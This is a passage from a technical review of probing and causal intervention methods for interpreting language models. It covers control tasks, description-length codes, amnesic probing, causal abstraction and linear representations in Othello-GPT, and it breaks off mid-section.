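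The choice between probes was less clear on a harder task, finding each word's parent. A multilayer probe was right 92.3% of the time and a simpler one 89.0%, but the multilayer probe's selectivity was −0.7, so it did slightly better on the control task than on real grammar. In this control task, each word always chose itself, the first word or the last word as its parent. Three possible rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags, so selectivity scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Hewitt and Liang thought that some information about sentence structure might be available only to a non-linear probe, and accepted that researchers might sometimes prefer one. They offered selectivity as a guide and set no threshold for a convincing result.

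### Description length

Researchers who used selectivity still had to choose a probe size, which could affect their results. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy.

They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. A confident correct prediction takes almost no bits, while a probability of 1/2 takes one bit. Bob also needs the probe, so the length of the message has to include the bits needed to send it.

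The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t_1 < t_2 < … < t_S = n. She sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe to encode the second. They retrain on everything Bob has received so far before each new block. The total length is

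L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | h_{t_i+1}, …, h_{t_{i+1}}),

where y stands for the labels, h for the activations, and p_i for the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Suppose there are two possible labels and 100 examples, in blocks that end at 10, 50 and 100. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe gives every later label a probability of 0.9 after training on those ten examples, the other 90 labels take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits. If the probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after ten examples and reaches 0.9 only after 50, the second block takes 40 bits and the total is about 58. The two final probes are equally good, but the labels were much easier to learn from the activations in the first case.

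Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows their results for the real and random tags. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't include context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
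| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Without a probe, Alice would need about 5,100 kilobits to send either set of tags. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on the sentence. But the message for the random tags was much longer than the one for the real tags, since a probe has to learn each word's random tag separately.

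They also tried ten different probe sizes on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the message was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Changing the random seed could also reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, while the message was consistently shorter for layer 1.

A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Its length is

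L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i)],

where θ is the probe's weights, α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution Alice learns. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cost in bits of moving from α to β. The second is the average cost of the labels. Training also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, probes for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in their two hidden layers, while those for the random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar results, so Voita and Titov concluded that needing little data and needing a small probe were signs of the same thing, a strong regularity in the activations.

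### The information was already in the sentence

Hewitt and Liang wanted probes that couldn't easily learn the task themselves. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they could find.

They started from the common description of probing as a way to find out how much information activations contain about a property. Information theory has a standard measure for this, mutual information:

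I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label, such as a part of speech, and R is the activation. H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, whatever the probe's size. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer.

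But this definition leads to an awkward result. Let S be the input sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of activations that BERT computes from it. Processing can lose information about a label but can't add any, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

Now assume that BERT never produces the same activation for two different inputs. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Recovering the sentence is also a kind of processing, so

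I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher can know this without training a probe. The argument doesn't depend on what BERT has learned, so it would also apply to a network with random weights, as long as that network gives different inputs different activations.

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes needed baselines but objected to control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task is little more than a lookup table. They also asked why researchers should penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language.

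They instead compared BERT's activations with word vectors that contain no information about context. They trained 50 probes for each comparison, kept the best, and measured how much uncertainty remained. They did this in 11 languages, using a multilingual BERT and word vectors from fastText. The table shows four of the languages.

| Language | Part of speech, word vectors | Part of speech, BERT | Grammatical relation, word vectors | Grammatical relation, BERT |
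|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 bits | 0.23 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Korean | 0.60 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Tamil | 0.47 bits | 0.58 bits | 1.23 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Turkish | 0.23 bits | 0.36 bits | 1.17 bits | 1.12 bits |

BERT left less uncertainty about parts of speech than the word vectors did in only five of the 11 languages. It left less uncertainty about grammatical relations, such as subject and object, in all 11, but Pimentel and colleagues described the gains as modest, at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Measuring the gains against the total understates BERT's contribution. In English, the word vectors left 1.00 bits of uncertainty about grammatical relations and BERT left 0.45, less than half as much.

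Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the results for Tamil and Turkish must come from the probes, because in their theory BERT can't contain less information than the word vectors. Even their best probes failed to extract information that was there in principle, which they blamed on the limited training data.

### Ease of extraction

This failure suggests the main reply to their objection. Researchers usually want to know whether a network has made grammatical information easy to extract, and mutual information can't measure that. Encrypting a sentence, for example, preserves all of its information, but the encrypted text is useless to a reader without the key. A layer of a neural network is similarly limited, because it has only a few simple operations for using what earlier layers pass on.

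Pimentel and colleagues themselves accepted that BERT might make information about syntax more accessible, and that simple probes could help show how a network arranges it. But they thought that counting a probe's layers was too crude a measure of how easily information could be extracted, and they called for a rigorous definition without offering one. Later that year, Pimentel and three other colleagues proposed *Pareto Probing*, which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

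Description length was already a candidate for such a definition. Mutual information limits how far Alice can compress the labels, but learning the probe also adds to the length of her message. Two sets of activations can therefore contain the same information and still have different code lengths. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. On the first layer, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. For identifying types of phrase, the codes were 570 and 1,081 kilobits long. But for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random network's variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter than the trained network's.

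Code length depends on the type of probe, how it is trained and the amount of data, so it measures how easy the information is for a particular kind of learner to extract. This seems unavoidable, because an encrypted sentence is easy to read with the key.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that the two sides' controls were equivalent as long as they were random. Hewitt and Liang had randomised the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues had controlled the activations. The paper recommended judging probes against a random control instead of by their loss alone.

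At the workshop, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) is a good example of how researchers then used probes. To test what language models had learned about geography, its authors trained probes on tasks such as predicting which countries share a border. They also trained each probe on randomly shuffled answers, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. For the task on borders, they reported selectivity. For tasks with numerical answers, they reported

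1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

For example, if the probe's error was 600 km with the real answers and 1,000 km with the shuffled ones, the score would be 0.4.

Shuffling the answers was a looser check than Hewitt and Liang's. Their random tags followed a rule that a probe could memorise in training and apply in the test. Shuffled answers usually leave no such rule, so a probe can do little better than guess on new examples. The comparison shows that the real task has a pattern the probe can learn, but it is weaker evidence of how much the probe could have memorised.

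*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found a problem with the original control task. It looked for linguistic information by prompting a language model, without training a separate classifier. This method was right on 74.48% of the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective method tested, while another test in the paper had shown the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that all of the accuracy on a control task comes from the probe, since activations contain the word's identity, which is enough to look up its random tag.

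None of these measures shows whether the network uses the information. Amnesic probing addressed that question in 2020 by removing information from activations.

### The same questions on newer models

Researchers still use both kinds of check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used random part-of-speech tags as a control task, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used description length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the control to a different shortcut. It used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work in a patching experiment. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels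 among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

The largest of these recent studies, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), returned to the layer-by-layer questions of 2019. It covered 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. Li and Subramani trained linear and multilayer probes at each layer to predict a word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). For the control task, they gave each word form a random label.

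Linear probes could predict inflection from every layer. Their accuracy was mostly above 90%, though in Turkish it was between 80% and 90%, and selectivity was about 40 to 60 points. Accuracy on lexemes started high and fell in later layers, most sharply in Turkish, where it dropped from 95% to 25%. Some researchers had described BERT as a kind of pipeline, with simpler grammar in its lower layers and more complex structure higher up. Li and Subramani found information about inflection in the higher layers too, even in much larger models. They did not test more complex structures, so their results cannot confirm or refute much of the pipeline account.

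Linear probes were also more selective than multilayer ones, as Hewitt and Liang had found with ELMo. For lexemes, the multilayer probes were more accurate but consistently less selective, and Li and Subramani thought some of the extra accuracy came from memorisation.

Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani took this to mean that the high accuracy in early layers came mostly from surface correlations. But recognising a lexeme is largely a matter of recognising a word, as is the control task, so a probe could have low selectivity even if the activations represented lexemes very clearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes low selectivity to mean that researchers can't tell whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features. This is a safer reading than concluding that the information is absent. Li and Subramani also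 noted that there are far more lexemes than inflections, and that probes made most of their errors on rare lexemes, so task difficulty might explain part of the difference between the two properties.

They also followed OLMo 2 and Pythia through training. Accuracy on inflection was already high at the earliest checkpoints they examined, while selectivity rose over the first few. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed this change.

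Finally, Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection inside the models. They took the difference between the average activations of two categories, such as past tense and "-ing" forms, and added a multiple of it to the activation of a word like "jumped". In most models, even moderate changes often had the intended effect, and they concluded that inflection was easy to control. However, they measured success by whether their own linear probe's prediction changed, and they had moved the activation in a direction that separates the two categories. As in the toy network, a change that flips a probe's prediction may leave the model's output the same.

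## 2020–2022: testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

From 2020, researchers developed two kinds of causal test for whether a network uses what a probe finds. One removes a property from an activation and measures how the network's predictions change. The other, called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with one from a different input.

### Removing a property from BERT

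*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech to predict words. If it does, removing the property should make its predictions worse. To remove a property, the paper used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Shauli Ravfogel and others had published the same year.

The researcher first trains a linear probe for the property. Elazar and colleagues used a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the property has two values, let w be the direction the probe uses to separate them. The researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along w:

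h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

w · h′ is zero for every activation, so the probe gives them all the same label. In the toy network, removing number this way would set h₁ to zero and leave the output unchanged. With more than two labels, the probe has a row of weights for each label, and the projection removes the directions of all the rows.

One round of removal may not be enough, because a network can store the same property along several directions. The researcher trains a new probe on the projected activations, removes its directions too, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped once a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. They then passed the projected activations to the rest of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

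Removing hundreds of directions might harm the predictions regardless of what those directions contained, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they added the correct label back as a short vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

The table shows the effects of removing six properties from BERT's final layer. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal.

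| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
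| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for removing random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although probes could detect the boundaries much better than chance. BERT's final layer therefore contained information about phrase boundaries that its word predictions did not depend on, at least in the linear form that the method removes. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might have used this information in an earlier layer.

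The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. A BERT activation has 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. Adding the correct relations back restored accuracy only to 74%, which suggests that the projection had also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues still concluded that BERT used grammatical relations to predict words. When they repeated the test with the words hidden from BERT, as in its training, accuracy fell from 57% to 4.7% whether they removed the relations or random directions, so by their own standard this test gave no evidence that BERT used the relations.

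The test with hidden words gave clearer results for the 12 parts of speech. Accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 55% for random directions, and most of the loss was on short grammatical words. BERT's accuracy dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". This makes sense, because knowing that a hidden word is a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, far fewer than the thousands of possible nouns.

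### How well probe accuracy predicted the effect

Elazar and colleagues reported almost no relationship between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property (rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). They concluded that high probe accuracy does not imply that later parts of a network use the information.

The phrase boundaries support that conclusion, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Probes for types of name had the highest accuracy in the table, yet they scored only 7 points higher than always guessing the most common label. Ranking the probes by this margin instead gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The loss also depends on how many directions the method removes, which is why Elazar and colleagues warned against comparing the importance of different properties.

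They also removed properties from earlier layers. When words were masked, removing parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could detect them accurately only towards the last layers. A probe therefore doesn't always work best in the layers where the information matters most.

This experiment also showed that linear removal can be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. BERT had recovered much of the information from traces that the linear probes missed. They therefore said that the information they removed only approximates the property, and urged caution about causal conclusions.

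### How removal can damage other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that projecting out a probe's direction can also remove too much. They proved that a probe may use features unrelated to the property it is trained to detect, even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Projecting out that probe's direction then damages the unrelated features.

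They illustrated the problem with a classifier that predicts a person's profession without using gender. Its activation has two entries, the first for gender and the second for profession, and it outputs the sign of the second. Most examples are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few are (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The sign of the first entry always gives the gender, so a probe for gender could use that entry alone, and its boundary would lie at a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies every example correctly, but its boundary lies at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes this distance, so it learns the weights w = (1, 1).

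Projecting out this direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so the classifier can no longer predict a profession for most people. A researcher would see its accuracy collapse and wrongly conclude that it had used gender. Removing a random direction instead wouldn't expose the mistake, because three-quarters of random directions would leave the right answer for the common examples. Adding gender back wouldn't expose it either. A retrained output layer could add the gender label (1 or −1) to the second entry and recover every profession, which would seem to confirm that losing gender had caused the errors.

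Kumar and colleagues then tested the method on classifiers they had trained not to use the property being removed. One used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They removed information about negation words, such as "never", which often appear in contradictions. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier eventually did no better than guessing. The accuracy of similar classifiers fell below 60% on two sets of tweets.

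Stopping the projections early did not reliably solve the problem. On artificial text, the first few projections mixed the features together and made the classifier depend more on the property. Kumar and colleagues concluded that amnesic probing would indicate that a model used a property when it did not.

Their proof depends on a correlation between the property and the task, which is hard to avoid in language. A word's part of speech, for instance, is closely tied to which word it is. The large effect of removing parts of speech from BERT is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed from the comparison with random directions. The null result for phrase boundaries is less open to this objection, because accidental damage would normally have lowered accuracy.

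### Removing a value or changing it

Many researchers call these methods causal probing. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) described a trade-off between the power of an intervention and the damage it may do to other features. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both on BERT.

They intervened on the number of a sentence's subject, as in "the boy with the keys [hidden verb] the door", and used separate probes, trained on different sentences, to check the changed activation. Completeness measures whether the intervention changed the subject's number as intended. If the intervention is meant to turn singular into plural, completeness is the probability p that the checking probe assigns to "plural". If it is meant to remove number altogether, the probe should assign equal probability to singular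 and plural, so completeness is 1 − 2|p − ½|. A second score measures how well the intervention preserves another property, here the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Intended change | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | New value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
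| FGSM | New value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Nullspace projection | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These results are for BERT's last layer. FGSM uses a probe's gradient to change the activation, as Giulianelli and colleagues did in 2018. Two other gradient methods had similar scores. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12.

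AlterRep and nullspace projection used the same linear probes. AlterRep pushes the activation across the probes' boundaries, while nullspace projection removes the directions that separate the two sides. After nullspace projection, the checking probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 0.83 on average.

Canby and colleagues thought the low scores might reflect a problem with removal itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An activation with number removed may be unlike any the network or the checking probe has processed, so the probe's output may mean little. The low scores could come from this mismatch as much as from information left behind. Either way, they are a reason to prefer changing a property to erasing it.

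### Swapping activations between sentences

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) copied real activations from one sentence to another to avoid using artificial ones. Their paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, appeared in the BlackboxNLP 2020 proceedings and contains an early example of the interchange intervention.

The task was to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. "She is dancing" entails "she is moving", because dancing is a kind of moving. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "she is not moving" entails "she is not dancing".

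To test whether a network could learn this rule, they built a dataset called Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI). They took sentences from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second but not vice versa, so each replacement produced one example labelled "entailment" and one labelled "neutral". The dataset has 2,678 examples, 1,202 of them with "not".

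A BERT model trained on SNLI was right on 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, apparently because it ignored the negation. Only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle it. Geiger and colleagues then trained the model further on some of the negated examples and tested it on others with different substituted nouns. Its accuracy on negated examples rose to 90.0%, while its accuracy on SNLI barely fell.

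The model now behaved as if it knew the rule, but it might have reached its answers in some other way. Geiger and colleagues wrote down a simple algorithm that solves the task:

1. Find the relation r between the two substituted words, which is "forward" if the premise has the more specific word and "reverse" if it has the more general one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse r.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is "forward" and "neutral" if it is "reverse".

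The relation r in the first step is the algorithm's only causal variable. To find where BERT might store it, the researchers trained linear probes at 36 places: each of the 12 layers at the two substituted words and at the marker that opens the input. They checked selectivity, following Hewitt and Liang. Probes for r had high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 places, so the results did little to narrow the search. Probes for the final answer succeeded at almost as many places.

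The interchange interventions were more specific. Suppose BERT processes example i, and the researcher replaces its activation at place L with the one from example j. If BERT stores r at L and uses it as the algorithm does, the new output should be

- the original answer to i, if r(i) = r(j);
- the opposite answer, if r(i) ≠ r(j).

In one illustration, example i has "trees" in the premise, "elms" in the hypothesis and "not" in both. The relation between the two nouns is "reverse", negation turns it into "forward", and the answer is "entailment". Example j has "pugs" and "dogs", so its relation is "forward". After the swap, the algorithm would use j's "forward" for i, negation would turn it into "reverse", and the answer should become "neutral". That answer depends on both the negation in i and the relation in j, so the swap tests how BERT combines the two.

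Geiger and colleagues tried some random swaps at each of the 36 places and chose the most promising place, the third layer at the substituted word in the hypothesis. They then tested every pair of examples there, about 7 million swaps. They looked for groups of examples in which every swap between members gave the output the algorithm predicted. Each group also had to include swaps that changed the answer, because a place with no effect on BERT's output would pass whenever the algorithm predicted no change.

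They found four separate groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each pair had passed or failed at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth. That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, though, because BERT probably treats similar sentences alike, so one successful swap makes others more likely. The largest group contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, which suggests that BERT handled related words in the same way.

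The probes could read r almost everywhere. The swaps showed that, for some examples, BERT used an activation at one place the way the algorithm uses r. Probes could not have provided this evidence, but it covered only 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset. Geiger and colleagues claimed only that BERT "partially" embedded the rule. They noted that their search might have missed larger groups, that BERT might store r in different places for different examples, and that swapping whole activations might be too crude. The workshop accepted the paper, which described its method as not yet formally grounded.

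### Finding a few neurons that control the output

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues dealt with the last of these problems by searching for individual entries of an activation, often called neurons or units. They presented the work at BlackboxNLP in 2022, after releasing a first version the year before. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, studied the same LSTM as Giulianelli and colleagues had in 2018, and Dieuwke Hupkes was an author of both papers. Unlike the 2018 intervention, the new one needed no probe and replaced only a few units:

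ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

The mask m has a 1 for each unit to replace and a 0 for each unit to keep, and b holds the replacement values. De Cao and colleagues trained both to make the network's preferred verb form less probable relative to the other form, while limiting the number of units replaced. A further penalty discouraged changes to the network's other predictions. Because gradients can't directly train a mask of exact zeros and ones, the training used a smooth approximation that still settles on exact values.

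They measured success by how often the intervention reversed the network's choice. The network had 1,300 hidden units. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | When the units changed | Choices reversed | Units replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | Only at the subject | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Singular or plural verb | At every word | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| "He" or "she" for a profession | Only at the subject | 95.8% | 5.7 |
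| "He" or "she" for a profession | At every word | 100% | 3.3 |

On five newly trained networks with the same design, changing an average of 4.7 units at the subject reversed 88.7% of verb choices. The method also found two units, 776 and 988, that Yair Lakretz and colleagues had identified in the original network by switching units off one at a time. It was faster than REINFORCE, a standard way to train discrete choices. In one comparison, the method reversed 92.3% of choices with 4.3 units in half an hour, while REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reverse 87.6% with six.

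De Cao and colleagues concluded that a small group of units controlled each choice and had no other discernible role. There is good support for the claim of control, but the claim that the units had no other role is less certain for changes made at every word, which disturbed the network's other predictions more than changes made only at the subject. The group also varied between runs. In 25 runs on verb number with changes at every word, the method always chose units 79, 498 and 776 but chose unit 988 in only 44%.

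The learned values are another reason for caution. To make the verb singular, the method set unit 776 to −1.00, a limit that an LSTM's hidden unit can approach but never reach. Forcing the unit to its limit shows that it can control the output, but is weaker evidence that its ordinary values do so when the network reads a sentence. Copying activations from real inputs gives better evidence of this because the network produces those values itself.

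### When any network matches any algorithm

Geiger and other colleagues later placed interchange interventions within a formal theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables makes corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. In 2020, the map treated a whole activation as a single variable. Their later method, distributed alignment search, trains a map φ so that a variable can lie along any directions in the activation. The researcher computes φ(h) from the activation h for each of two inputs, swaps the part that should hold the variable, and applies the inverse of φ to get an ordinary activation back. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's.

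The usual φ is a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
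- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain most of the result. If every activation identifies its input, a powerful enough φ can compute which inputs took part in a swap and what the algorithm would answer. If every answer has an activation that leads to it, the inverse of φ can produce that activation. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, so the swap gives no evidence about how the network computes its answers.

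Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. With a non-linear φ, Pythia language models with random weights matched the algorithm's output after 100% of swaps, even though they can't do the task. The proof doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

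The maps did not always work in practice. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms matched the network only about half the time, whichever type of map was used. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the map φ still being too simple. φ also failed when the test sentences about gifts used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs.

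Tiago Pimentel, who supervised this work, had led the 2020 paper arguing against limiting the power of probes. Its argument relied on the same assumption about different inputs and implied that a powerful enough probe could find any property of the sentence, just as a powerful enough φ can find any algorithm. Experiments on random networks exposed the weakness in both cases. For probes, Zhang and Bowman had already found good performance on an untrained LSTM.

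The choice of map could also change conclusions about layers, as the choice of measure had with ELMo. With linear maps, the small network matched two of the algorithms much less well at its third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared when the maps were non-linear.

The remedies are similar too. Sutter and colleagues report that Aryaman Arora and others adapted Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction in 2024. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough once a language model had trained for longer. Voita and Titov similarly found that labels are easier to learn from a trained network's activations.

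The most direct answer is to require φ to be linear. A rotation can't act as a lookup table from inputs to answers, so the theorem no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps became more successful during training as the model got better at the task, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively persuasive but could not justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model gave the right answer, so they too may have learned part of the task.

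A linear map will also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. At BlackboxNLP in 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues presented small recurrent networks that store sequences this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes these networks, but reports that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Linearity was therefore a reasonable but unproven assumption for such models.

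Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps connect features that have no causal link in the network, producing what looks like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the subject's gender appeared to control the verb's number. Pure rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps, but adding a further linear step made these false connections more likely. The paper recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, but only with rigorous checks that the apparent causal pathway is real.

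## 2023: linear probes on a game model, and two communities meet

A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that such a probe can also miss information stored linearly, if the researcher chooses the wrong labels. They presented the work at BlackboxNLP, although Neel Nanda came from the mechanistic interpretability community, which had mostly published on blogs and forums. That year's workshop ended with a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability.

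### A language model trained on Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

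Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token represented a square, and the model received no information about the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. The researchers also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the model's success.

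Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer of the model, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the model's best layer. Their error rate on the untrained network was about 25%, so their accuracy depended on what the model had learned in training. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

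They also tested whether the model used this information. They changed its activations with the same kind of gradient update that Giulianelli and colleagues had used in 2018, so that the probe's output would match a board with one disc changed. They then compared the legal moves on the changed board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting an error for each illegal move on the model's list and each legal move missing from it. The model averaged 0.12 errors after the intervention and 2.68 without it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

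### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post about roughly 20 hours of work, Nanda explained why he doubted that the representation was non-linear. He expected networks to represent features as directions in their activations, because each layer can easily read a direction with a matrix multiplication. He also distrusted powerful tools such as gradient descent, which can push a network far from its normal behaviour.

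He started with individual neurons and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on square D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was to move. In both cases, D1 held one of the opponent's discs and E2 held one of the current player's. Representing discs by whose turn it is, rather than by colour, is natural for a model that predicts both players' moves under the same rules.

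Nanda then trained a linear probe on the positions where black was to move. It was almost always right, and it also worked fairly well when white was to move if he swapped its answers for the two colours.

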